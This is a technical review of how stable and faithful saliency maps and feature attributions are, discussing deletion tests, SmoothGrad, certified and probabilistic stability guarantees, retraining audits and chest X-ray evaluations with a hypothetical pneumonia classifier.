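*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) collected the ten best models for each of 81 tabular datasets. For one dataset, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another, although the models were almost equally accurate. Rankings like these reflect both real differences between models and errors in the attribution method. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) found that hyperparameter tuning and the choice of similarity measure both affect comparisons of explanations between models.

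Keeping only the most accurate image classifiers, as a hospital might, doesn't seem to make their saliency maps agree more. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared the top 5 to 25 per cent of features in maps from models that performed almost equally well. On image datasets, the overlap hardly changed as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ for differences in performance changed.

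When networks in the Rashomon set use different features, their maps should differ. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) warns that when its check for differences between models almost never applies, the attribution method may be hiding real differences.

We can look for real differences between the networks without trusting their maps. The engineer could cover the lower right lung in the patient's X-ray and run both networks again. If the first network's probability falls sharply and the second's doesn't, their maps ought to differ. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues tested their brain-scan classifiers in a similar way.

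### The case for stability

Someone who relies on a saliency map usually wants it to be useful for new cases, as well as to describe one network accurately. If a network marks the lower right lung only because one patient was in the training set, even a faithful map of that network is a poor guide to the next patient. Fel and colleagues based their stability measures on this reasoning, and their experiment gives it some support.

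They measured faithfulness by hiding sets $B$ of pixels, each covering 15 per cent of the image, and correlating the total score of the hidden pixels with the drop in the output:

$$\mu F = \mathrm{Corr}_B \Big( \sum_{i \in B} S_i, \; f_c(x) - f_c(x_{B \to 0}) \Big)$$

On ImageNet, input gradients had a faithfulness score of 0.47 and RISE had 0.67. When Fel and colleagues damaged the networks with noise or wrong labels, these scores stayed about the same, but MeGe and ReCo both fell.

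A good measure of faithfulness should produce these flat scores, though, because a faithful map of a damaged network shows how the damaged network works. MeGe and ReCo detected the networks' less general strategies, not a loss of accuracy in the maps. Fel and colleagues similarly describe faithfulness as a first step and use stability as an additional criterion. They prefer RISE to Grad-CAM on these grounds, although RISE works by hiding pixels, which may give it an advantage in a test that also hides them.

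A more direct argument would show that unstable maps are also the unfaithful ones. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a model's uncertainty predicts both faults. They measure **epistemic uncertainty**, the part that comes from having too little relevant data, as the variance of the predictions across an ensemble:

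$$U(x) = \mathrm{Var}_m\big[ f_m(x) \big]$$

The index $m$ runs over the trees in a random forest, or over 50 predictions from a neural network, each made with different units switched off at random. Since $U$ takes little computation, one can calculate it first, then withhold explanations for uncertain cases or use more computation on them.

Most of the evidence comes from four tabular datasets and five kinds of model. In the clearest test, Mikriukov and colleagues used a random forest, divided the cases into three groups by uncertainty, and drew 50 from each. They added noise and compared the rankings of SHAP scores before and after. Explanations were much less stable for the most uncertain group at every noise level, on all three datasets large enough for this test.

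They then discarded the more uncertain half of a pool of noisy cases and counted an explanation as stable if its rank agreement (Kendall's $\tau$) was at least 0.7. The shares of stable explanations before discarding can be calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Dataset | Stable before discarding | Stable among the half kept | Mean agreement before | Mean agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
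| Rice varieties | 88% | 100% | 0.879 | 0.965 |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 0.821 | 0.937 |
| Wine quality | 65% | 73.5% | 0.740 | 0.777 |

The approach did not always work. With a neural network and LIME on the wine data, discarding the most uncertain 70 per cent lowered the mean agreement from 0.747 to 0.722.

The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the one to five features with the highest SHAP scores by their median values and measured how far the log-odds moved. They moved more for cases with low uncertainty, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more faithful explanations. But a forest's trees disagree most near the decision boundary, where the log-odds are close to zero. If the evidence for an uncertain case is weak, replacing its most important features will move the log-odds only a little, even if the SHAP ranking is perfect. A fairer test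 would compare this movement with the effect of replacing random features in the same cases.

A second experiment added meaningless noise features to the data and retrained the models. SHAP gave these features a larger share of the total score in uncertain cases. This share is an error in the explanation only if the model ignored the noise features. If the model had learned to use them, the explanation was correct and the flaw was in the model, as with Fel and colleagues' damaged networks.

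The image experiment did not test faithfulness. It used 100 photographs of tomato leaves, seven noise levels from 0 to 0.2, and maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Mikriukov and colleagues averaged the uncertainty and the SSIM over all the images at each noise level, and found a rank correlation of −1.0 between the averages. But any two averages would have this correlation if one rose steadily with noise and the other fell steadily. The result doesn't show that, at a given noise level, images with higher uncertainty have less stable maps. Some example images suggest this, with an SSIM above 0.47 for confident cases and about 0.3 for uncertain ones at the highest noise level. Correlating uncertainty with SSIM across the 100 images at each noise level would have tested whether the pattern holds.

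### Deletion and insertion tests

A claim that stability tracks faithfulness is only as good as the test of faithfulness behind it. The most common tests for images alter the pixels in the order of their saliency scores. In a **deletion test**, software removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records the class probability after each step. In an **insertion test**, it starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after step $k$ of $K$, both tests report the area under the curve:

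$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A low area is good for deletion and a high area is good for insertion.

Deletion and insertion tests can rate the same map differently. Suppose a network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 if it finds a sign in the lung or a sign at the edge of the heart, and 0.1 if it finds neither. A patient has both signs, and the image has five regions. A map that ranks the lung first and the heart second gets a deletion area of 0.26. A map that ranks the lung first and the heart last gets 0.74, because the probability stays high until the heart is removed. Both maps get 0.9 for insertion, since restoring the lung is enough. Insertion tests whether the top regions are sufficient for the prediction, so it can't show that a map has missed a second reason.

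The altered images are also unlike anything in the training data. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that deleting half the pixels moved an image by about 39,000 units for most methods, compared with about 300 for tests that stay close to the original. The network's output may fall because of the black patches themselves rather than the loss of the evidence it relied on. A method called ROAR addresses this by retraining the network after each removal, but it then tests new networks instead of the one that produced the map.

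The value used to replace pixels also matters. Black patches hide little in the dark parts of an X-ray, and a test that uses black favours attribution methods with a black baseline. Saturation is another problem in very confident networks, and it distorted the scores of Sharma and colleagues.

Some faithfulness measures give good scores to uninformative maps. **Average drop** keeps the pixels that a map marks as important, darkens the rest, and measures how much the model's output falls. Fake-CAM marks nearly every pixel, so the output barely changes, and it had the best average drop of all the methods that Xu-Darme and colleagues tested. A study that used only the Lipschitz estimate and average drop would have found Fake-CAM's maps to be both the most stable and the most faithful.

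For the seven real methods, the rank correlation between the Lipschitz estimate and six measures of faithfulness averaged 0.49. It was 0.82 for two measures that use tiny changes to the image, and 0.04 for deletion. These figures are imprecise because there are only seven methods, but they vary enough that a researcher could find a strong correlation or almost none by choosing the measure.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when developers train a network to have consistent maps. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour. They trained one version of the network normally and another with an added penalty, called contrastive Grad-CAM consistency, which is smaller when the map of a cropped or flipped image matches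 the cropped or flipped map of the original. The penalty also pushes the maps of different patients apart, so the network can't satisfy it by producing the same map for every image.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
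| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by region (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the faithfulness tests gave one improvement, one decline and one tie. The standard deviations across the five folds were between 0.04 and 0.07, so neither the improvement nor the decline is clear. The insertion and deletion results would fit a network whose map concentrated on the tumour while it still used evidence elsewhere, as in the example with two signs, but the experiment can't establish this.

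For pituitary tumours, both of Akter and colleagues' networks had accuracies above 94 per cent, but less than 6 per cent of the saliency fell inside the tumour. Either the networks used something other than the tumour or Grad-CAM's maps misrepresented what they used, and the location of the heat map doesn't show which. The experiment therefore separates localisation from faithfulness. It leaves open how either relates to stability, because Akter and colleagues used a single random seed and showed only examples of the consistency that the penalty was supposed to improve, without measuring it.

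### Steadier maps through smoothing

Developers can also make maps more stable without changing the network by using SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) analyses the resulting gain in stability and loss of fidelity.

Their stability error is the most that exchanging one training image can change the expected distance between a map and the average map over all training sets. Suppose training takes $T$ steps, with a step size of at most $c/t$ at step $t$, on $n$ images. With $q = 1/(\beta c + 1)$, they prove for input gradients that

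$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}} \leq \frac{\Gamma \, (2cL)^{q} \, T^{1-q}}{q \, (n - 1)}$$

where $L$ and $\beta$ limit how sharply the loss and its gradient change with the weights, and $\Gamma$ depends on the size of the weights and images.

With the number of training steps $T$ fixed, the bound falls about twenty-fold as the training set size $n$ grows from 50 to 1,000 images. But developers usually fix the number of passes through the data, so $T$ grows in proportion to $n$. The bound then falls only 4.6-fold if $\beta c = 1$, and the improvement nearly disappears for larger values of $\beta c$. The bound also covers replacing only one image. Bounding the effect of replacing all $n$ means adding up $n$ such bounds, which cancels the factor of $n - 1$. The bound therefore guarantees little about what would happen if a hospital used images from entirely different patients.

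For SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^{-q}$. Doubling the noise divides it by about 1.4 if $\beta c = 1$. The cost is a larger **fidelity error**, the distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient, which is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}} \leq \Lambda \, \sigma \sqrt{m}$$

for an image with $m$ input values and a constant $\Lambda$ that depends on the weights.

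The stability bound goes to zero as the noise grows because the maps themselves shrink towards zero. If the class score never exceeds $M$ in size, the smoothed gradient can't be longer than $M/\sigma$. With enough noise, every network's map is therefore nearly empty and the maps barely differ, which is a problem with treating stability as a goal in itself.

Smoothing with moderate noise shrinks the maps, but it can also make different networks' maps agree more on which pixels rank highest. Ye and Farnia compared two ResNet50 networks trained on separate sets of photographs. For input gradients, noise of 15 per cent of the pixel range doubled the overlap of the top pixels and raised the SSIM from 0.163 to 0.227. For Grad-CAM, smoothing raised the overlap to 0.158 but slightly lowered the SSIM, to 0.846. In another experiment, with ten networks trained on ten separate splits, more noise reduced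 the variance of the maps but moved them further from the unsmoothed maps.

"Fidelity" here means closeness to the raw gradient, which doesn't always reflect what the network used. For Sundararajan and colleagues' function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, even though the output depends on $x$. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ sometimes samples points below 1, where the gradient is 1, and returns an average of 0.16. This difference from the raw gradient is an error by Ye and Farnia's definition, but 0.16 is arguably the more truthful answer. Stability does trade off against fidelity to the gradient, but a steadier map is not necessarily a worse account of the network.

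### When is stability necessary?

Ye and Farnia suggest that someone debugging a misclassification should put fidelity first, while someone looking for new phenomena should put stability first. A standard decomposition makes the reason precise. Let $P$ be the pattern in the population that a researcher hopes to find, and let $\mu$ be the average map over all training sets and seeds. The expected squared error of a map from one trained network is

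$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert S - P \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu - P \rVert^2$$

The first term is the explanation variance. If it is large, a map from one network is a poor guide to the disease, whatever the attribution method. Learning about the disease from a single model therefore requires low variance, including both sampling variance and seed variance. Low variance isn't sufficient, because the second term can be large even when the map is perfectly stable. A researcher who can train many networks on different patients can tolerate less stable individual maps, because averaging them reduces the first term.

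When a saliency map is used to describe one deployed network, its error is $\lVert S(f) - T(f) \rVert$, which doesn't depend on the variance over other networks. If an engineer retrains the hospital's network and gets a different heat map, neither map can be taken as a picture of pneumonia. To find out whether the first map describes the first network, the engineer has to alter the marked part of the lung in realistic ways and compare the effect on that network with the effect of equally large changes elsewhere.

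## Can stability be proved, and what would the proof cover?

The experiments so far measured how much saliency maps changed across several training runs or altered images. Another training run or alteration could always have changed them more. A guarantee also covers training runs or alterations that nobody has tried, so it has to specify exactly which ones it covers.

A complete guarantee has four parts: the property that stays the same, the set of changes it survives, the probability that the statement holds (and what that probability is taken over), and the assumptions behind the proof. For the invented hospital, the guarantee might be that the brightest tenth of the pneumonia map keeps the same pixels under any change to the X-ray below a certain size, with a 0.1 per cent risk of error from sampling, provided the network stays fixed. Most disagreement over whether a map is "provably stable"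 comes from leaving out one of these parts.

### Small changes to the image

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee for each pixel separately. Earlier certificates bounded a single similarity score for the whole map, which doesn't tell a radiologist which parts of the map are secure. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the map, label the top $K$ per cent of pixels 1 and label the rest 0.
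2. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$, and repeat the first step on each copy.
3. Let the copies vote on each pixel. If one label has a probability above $\tau = 0.75$, allowing a 0.1 per cent risk of error, the pixel gets that label. Otherwise the method abstains.
4. Calculate the radius within which the vote is secure, $R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With these settings, $R = 0.15 \times 0.674 = 0.10$.

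The fourth step works because a small change $\delta$ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. If a pixel has label 1 with probability $p$ before the change, then afterwards its probability is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

For $p = 0.75$, this bound is 0.63 after a change of length 0.05, and 0.5 after a change of length 0.10. Beyond that, the other label could win. Within the radius, the bound guarantees only that the majority label stays the same. The vote on the changed image could be 0.6, and the method would then abstain, although Anani and colleagues state the theorem as if the result stays exactly the same.

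The proof needs no assumption about the network or the attribution method, so it covers ReLU networks, whose sudden jumps made the covariance formula fail. But the certified radius is very small. It limits the total length of the change across all 150,528 colour values of the image. If those values run from 0 to 1, a change spread evenly over the image can alter each one by only 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. The attack that Repetto and colleagues used on medical images could change each pixel by up to 2/255, which on an image of this size gives a length of up to about 3, thirty times the certified radius. Using a different scanner or strong JPEG compression also changes an image by far more than the radius allows.

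A larger radius requires more noise or a stricter vote, and a stricter vote requires more copies. At $\tau = 0.95$, no method certified anything, because even a unanimous vote isn't enough. A label with a true probability of 0.95 would receive all 100 votes 0.6 per cent of the time, which exceeds the permitted risk of 0.1 per cent.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, using four convolutional networks and one vision transformer, for which they left out two of the methods. They computed maps both at the input pixels and at each network's last spatial layer, and enlarged the last-layer maps to the size of the image.

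At the input, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), while input gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients had almost none. All the methods had higher shares at the last layer. On the convolutional networks, input gradients and Guided Backprop had the highest rates there, but their maps were an almost constant grid pattern. To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and measured how many of the certified top pixels fell in the photograph of the class in question. Input gradients and Guided Backprop did about as well as chance. Deleting their top pixels still lowered the network's confidence sharply, which Anani and colleagues attribute to damage from the grid pattern itself.

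The certification rate can also mislead because it counts pixels certified as unimportant (0) as well as those certified as important (1). Suppose a method returned a fresh random map for every noisy copy. With $K = 10$, each pixel would land in the bottom 90 per cent nine times out of ten, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so with enough copies the method would certify every pixel as unimportant. With $K = 30$ or $K = 50$, it would certify none. Rates at low $K$ therefore need to be compared with a chance level, as overlap scores do.

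RISE and LRP had the best balance of certification, localisation and deletion-test results. But RISE uses 6,000 random masks per map, so mapping 100 noisy copies of one image takes 600,000 runs of the network.

The certified map is also less detailed, because it has no scores and only three values (important, unimportant and abstain). Using several values of $K$ recovers a coarse ranking. For a photograph of a fish, LRP's certified pixels covered the whole fish at $K = 50$ and the eye at $K = 5$. For Integrated Gradients, the method abstained on nearly all the top pixels. The guarantee covers only the vote over noisy copies, so a hospital that wanted to rely on it would have to show the radiologist that vote instead of the original heat map.

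### Revealing more of the image

Two other papers prove a different property that they call stability. In their definition, the marked pixels stay fixed and the network's prediction must stay the same when more of the image becomes visible.

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) cut each image into 64 patches and mark the most important ones, typically a quarter. They show the network only the marked patches, with the others set to zero. The explanation is stable if the network predicts the same class whichever other patches they add. In one of their examples, adding a single patch substantially changed the confidence of a network that classifies pneumonia in chest X-rays.

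Checking every possible addition to 16 marked patches would take $2^{48}$ runs of the network. Xue and colleagues avoid this by changing the network. Their smoothed version hides each patch at random, keeping it with probability $\lambda$, and averages the original network's predictions over many such masks. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the smoothed network's two highest class probabilities when it sees the marked patches. The prediction then survives the addition of any $r$ patches, where

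$$r \leq \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

When one patch is added, the smoothing still hides it in a share $1 - \lambda$ of the masks, so the class probabilities for those masks don't change. In the remaining share $\lambda$, a class probability can change by at most 1, so its average over all masks changes by at most $\lambda$. The leading class can lose $\lambda$ while the runner-up gains $\lambda$, so each added patch narrows the gap between them by at most $2\lambda$.

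With a gap of 0.6, the guarantee covers one added patch at $\lambda = 1/4$ and two at $\lambda = 1/8$. The gap can't exceed 1, so the guarantee never covers more than four patches at $\lambda = 1/8$, where the network receives only an eighth of the image on average. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, most of all for ResNet50. A second guarantee of the same form starts from the whole image and covers hiding up to $r$ unmarked patches. Both guarantees would need $r = 24$ to cover every combination of the 48 unmarked patches. Xue and colleagues also searched for additions that change the prediction and often found none, even after adding up to half the patches, so the proof is probably very conservative.

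This guarantee is deterministic. Xue and colleagues link the random masks so that only 64 different masks exist, which lets the software compute the average exactly.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give up that certainty and can leave the network as it is. Their stability rate is the share of all additions of up to $r$ patches that preserve the prediction. They estimate it by trying $N$ random additions. By a standard inequality, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1 - \delta$ if

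$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that takes 738 additions. If none of the additions tried changes the prediction, $N \geq \ln \delta / \ln(1 - \varepsilon)$ additions are enough. For the same settings, after 59 additions without a change, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of additions change the prediction.

This second result is weaker than a certificate of hard stability, the property that no addition changes the prediction, although Jin and colleagues call it one. When 49 of 196 patches are marked, there are 10,879 ways to add up to two more. If exactly one of them changed the prediction, 59 random trials would almost certainly miss it.

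In their tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, sampling gave useful guarantees for many more added patches than smoothing did. LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than randomly chosen patches.

Neither guarantee covers a change in the saliency map. The earlier network needed only one of two signs of pneumonia, so a map that marks the lung and misses the heart is perfectly stable in this sense, since the lung sign is enough whatever else becomes visible. Xue and colleagues note that marking the entire image is trivially stable, because nothing remains to be added.

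### New training data

A hospital that updates its network with new patients needs a guarantee about changes to the training set. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, derive a bound for this case in two steps. The first limits how far the weights $\theta$ move when a developer fine-tunes a trained network on a shifted dataset:

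$$\lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert \leq \sqrt{\frac{L \, d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}} + C$$

Here $d$ is the size of the shift, measured as the smallest possible total distance between pairs when each old example is matched with a new one. $L$ is an upper limit on how sharply the first model responds to changes in its input, $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Quadrupling the shift doubles the first term, and quadrupling the weight decay halves it.

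The second step turns a change in the weights into a change in the input gradient, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert S(f_2, x) - S(f_1, x) \rVert \leq \Lambda \, \lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert$$

For a network with one hidden layer, $\Lambda$ grows with the size of the weights and with the maximum curvature of the activation function. This maximum is infinite for a ReLU, because it has a sharp corner, but finite for softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU.

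The assumptions are strong. The loss has to be quadratic near the solution, training has to reach a unique minimum, which deep networks don't have, and the second step assumes Gaussian inputs. Meyer and colleagues say they don't intend the bounds to be numerically tight, and use them to predict which training choices help. The bounds also contain no term that shrinks as the training set grows, so we can't use them to compare training sets of 50 and 1,000 images. As defined, $d$ ignores the labels, so correcting every diagnosis in the dataset would count as no shift.

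The results matched the predictions in experiments on three tabular datasets with 6 to 23 features. In one experiment, Meyer and colleagues trained networks on health statistics from before 2012, then trained new ones from the same initial weights on the full dataset. The average change in the gradient was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a decay of 0.001 and 0.003 with a decay of 0.01. At a decay of 0.001, replacing the ReLU with softplus lowered the change further, to as little as 0.076.

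Some of the drop to 0.003 may come from smaller gradients, since strong weight decay can leave a nearly blank map. But on loan data, strong weight decay and low curvature also increased agreement between networks on the five most important features, and that score doesn't depend on gradient size. SmoothGrad had the highest agreement of the four attribution methods. With noise added to the loan data, two networks shared 94 per cent of their top five features under SmoothGrad and 55 per cent under plain gradients.

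Meyer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the existing network rather than training a new one, because this keeps the new weights closer to the old ones. That suits their purpose of keeping the advice given to loan applicants valid after an update. For a researcher studying a disease, fine-tuning has the same drawback as pretraining. The new map resembles the old one partly because the new network started from the old weights.

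### The best model that nobody has

The guarantees above compare one map with another. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, instead try to enclose the explanation of the best possible model, $f^*$, which nobody knows. From the training data they construct a set $\mathcal{C}$ such that

$$P\big(S(f^*) \in \mathcal{C}\big) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

with $1 - \alpha$ usually 95 per cent. If one of the models under consideration describes exactly how the labels arise, then $f^*$ is that model, and the set encloses the pattern in the population. This is the aim of a researcher who uses a classifier to study a disease.

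Marx and colleagues offer three constructions. The *frequentist* one needs a limit $\epsilon_n$ on the difference between any model's loss on the $n$ training examples and its loss in the population. The model with the lowest population loss then has a training loss within $2\epsilon_n$ of the lowest training loss. They therefore search for the most extreme explanations among all models that fit this well, and report the range. In the earlier example with one training image and two pixels, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, so the range for the lung pixel would be unlimited unless something else restricts the weights.

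The *Bayesian* construction starts from a prior, a probability distribution over models before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. It then draws models from the updated distribution, computes each one's explanation and keeps the middle 95 per cent of the explanations. For deep networks, exact draws usually take too much computation.

The *conformal* construction needs only the prior. It draws a model at random, uses it to label the training inputs, and trains a new model on those labels. Because the first model is known, the error in the new model's explanation can be measured. Repeating this 100 times shows how large the error usually is, which sets the margin around the real map. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the coverage holds on average over models from the prior and may not hold for the dataset at hand.

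Marx and colleagues tested the three on simulated data with 100 examples and three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They compared the three with a naive set, which was the spread of explanations over 100 refitted models.

| Set | Contains the true explanation | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over refitted models | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
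| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

The naive set is by far the narrowest and misses the truth about half the time. In one example, only the first of the two correlated features affected the outcome, yet the refitted models consistently gave it too little importance, so they agreed partly because they shared the same error.

The coverage of the other sets depends on their assumptions. When the prior had the wrong mean, the Bayesian set's coverage of the truth fell to 75 per cent, while the conformal set's was still 99 per cent.

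For images, Marx and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10, 100 or 1,000 handwritten digits and used the conformal construction to put a range around each pixel's SHAP score. The ranges were widest with 10 digits, narrowed rapidly as the training set grew and were negligible at 10,000, as one would want. But the coverage depends on the prior. They tried a plain Gaussian over all the weights and one centred on a network partly trained on other digits. Nobody can check the coverage on real digits, because their true explanations are unknown. Even if each range had a 95 per cent chance of containing the true score, an average of about 39 of a digit's 784 pixels would have true scores outside their ranges.

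### What a retraining audit can show

Seed variance is the easiest part of explanation variance to measure, but most proofs about it concern predictions rather than explanations. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) train several networks with different seeds and let them vote on each case. The ensemble abstains if the vote is too close. At a 5 per cent significance level, if ten networks split between two classes, at least nine must agree for the ensemble to answer. The ensemble then has at most a 5 per cent chance of giving an answer other than the one most common among all possible trainings.

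That guarantee doesn't extend to saliency maps. Black and colleagues prove that for any binary classifier, another one exists that assigns the same label to every possible input but has almost arbitrary gradients. Their construction starts with an unrelated bounded function and adds a constant in each region where the label is the same, chosen to give the function the right sign there. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, so outside a thin strip along the decision boundary the new classifier has the gradients of the unrelated function. The two classifiers' scores must differ, since equal scores everywhere would mean equal gradients. In the experiments, averaging over an ensemble roughly doubled the agreement between attributions, but no proof supports this result.

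Correlated features also limit what any proof could guarantee. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all the features can both reflect how much each model relies on them and stay the same across retrainings. If one good model relies more on the first of two such features and another relies more on the second, the ranking must be wrong about one model, change between models, or leave the two features tied.

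An engineer can still test the seeds directly and attach a probability to the result. Suppose the hospital retrains its network $m$ times with independent seeds and compares each new map of one patient's X-ray with the map from the deployed network. Beforehand, the engineer decides what counts as a materially different map, for example one that shares less than half of its top 10 per cent of pixels with the original. If the true rate of such maps is $q$, the chance of seeing none is $(1 - q)^m$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

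$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

| Retrainings, none materially different | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Five matching maps are therefore weak evidence. If one retraining in ten moved the heat map from the lung to the heart, five retrainings would still all match 59 per cent of the time. The 59 matching maps in the table are the same number as in Jin and colleagues' test, because both count successes in a row. A single different map among 30 raises the bound from 9.5 to 15 per cent.

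Comparing every map with every other helps less than the number of pairs suggests. Thirty networks form 435 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each network appears in 29 of them. Putting $m = 435$ into the formula would therefore give an unjustified bound of 0.7 per cent.

The bound also covers only one patient at a time. For 200 patients, the engineer could divide the 5 per cent risk that the bound is wrong among them, which raises the number of retrainings needed for a 5 per cent bound from 59 to 162. Alternatively, the engineer could count a retraining as a failure if the map changes materially for any of the 200 patients, which needs only 59 retrainings but makes the test much harder to pass.

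All of this covers only changes in the random seed on one dataset. It doesn't cover new patients, and resampling the existing ones is no substitute for them. Suppose one pneumonia patient in a hundred shows a certain sign. A training set with 50 pneumonia patients has a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of it, and every resample of that set will then lack it too. Likewise, if all the pneumonia X-rays carry a marker from one ward, they will carry it in every resample. The naive set of Marx and colleagues has this weakness.

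The same formula can cover new patients only if each of the $m$ networks has its own training set, with no patients in common. Training 59 networks on 200 patients each would take 11,800 patients. The 5,216 training images of children's chests that Sharma and colleagues drew on would provide at most 26 separate sets of 200, and if all 26 maps matched, the bound would be 11 per cent. That bound would apply only to similar children X-rayed in the same way. A hospital with only a few hundred labelled X-rays has too few to run this test.

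### Faithfulness and medical relevance

None of these proofs limits how far a map can be from what the network used. The central blob that Xu-Darme and colleagues used as a control would pass both the pixel certificate and the retraining audit. Marx and colleagues' set of explanations could shrink to that single map and still contain the best model's "explanation".

The guarantees of Xue, Jin and their colleagues depend on how the network responds to the marked pixels. But a map can satisfy these guarantees and still leave out part of what the network used, so its faithfulness needs separate evidence.

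A saliency map can be stable and correct without being medically relevant. Marx and colleagues come closest to addressing relevance because they try to explain the process that produced the data, but they caution that even a correct explanation of that process need not be causal. If most pneumonia X-rays in the population come from a ward that leaves a metal marker in the picture, the best predictor of the label may use the marker. A narrow uncertainty set around a faithful map of that predictor would then correctly highlight the marker.

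## What would stability prove to a clinician or a regulator?

A clinician who sees a heat map next to a prediction has to decide whether to believe that prediction about one patient, while a regulator has to decide whether a device is safe for every patient whose X-rays it will read. A stable map might reassure either of them, and several studies have tested saliency maps with these users in mind.

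### Four tests on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues, in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight attribution methods on two public datasets of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images labelled for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The other has 14,863 images labelled for pneumonia. They fine-tuned InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 on each dataset and applied four criteria:

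1. Localisation: the map should match the area that experts marked better than an average of all the marked areas, which is the same for every patient.
2. Sensitivity to weights: the maps before and after randomising the weights should be less alike than two randomly chosen maps from the trained network.
3. Repeatability: the maps from two separately trained copies of InceptionV3 should have an SSIM above 0.5.
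4. Reproducibility: the maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 should have an SSIM above 0.5.

Two of the eight methods are new to this report. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image, and Guided Grad-CAM combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM.

| Method | Passed on pneumothorax | Passed on pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | none | weights |
| SmoothGrad | none | weights |
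| Integrated Gradients | none | none |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | none | weights |
| Grad-CAM | weights | weights, repeatability, reproducibility |
| Guided Backprop | weights | weights, repeatability |
| Guided Grad-CAM | weights, repeatability | weights, repeatability, reproducibility |
| XRAI | localisation, repeatability | localisation, repeatability, reproducibility |

No method passed all four criteria on either dataset. XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, compared with 0.176 and 0.270 for SmoothGrad. It was also the only method that located disease better than the average of the marked areas. But it failed the weight test on both datasets because its maps stayed too similar when the network had learned nothing. A hospital that judged methods by stability and plausibility alone would therefore have chosen XRAI despite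 this failure.

Arun and colleagues measured localisation by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For pneumothorax, the saliency methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a U-Net, a network trained on the outlines, scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while RetinaNet, a detection network, scored 0.596. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located pneumonia better with random weights than with trained ones. Arun and colleagues recommend training a detection or segmentation network if the aim is to locate the disease. This requires experts to mark where the disease is in the training images, which costs more than labelling them.

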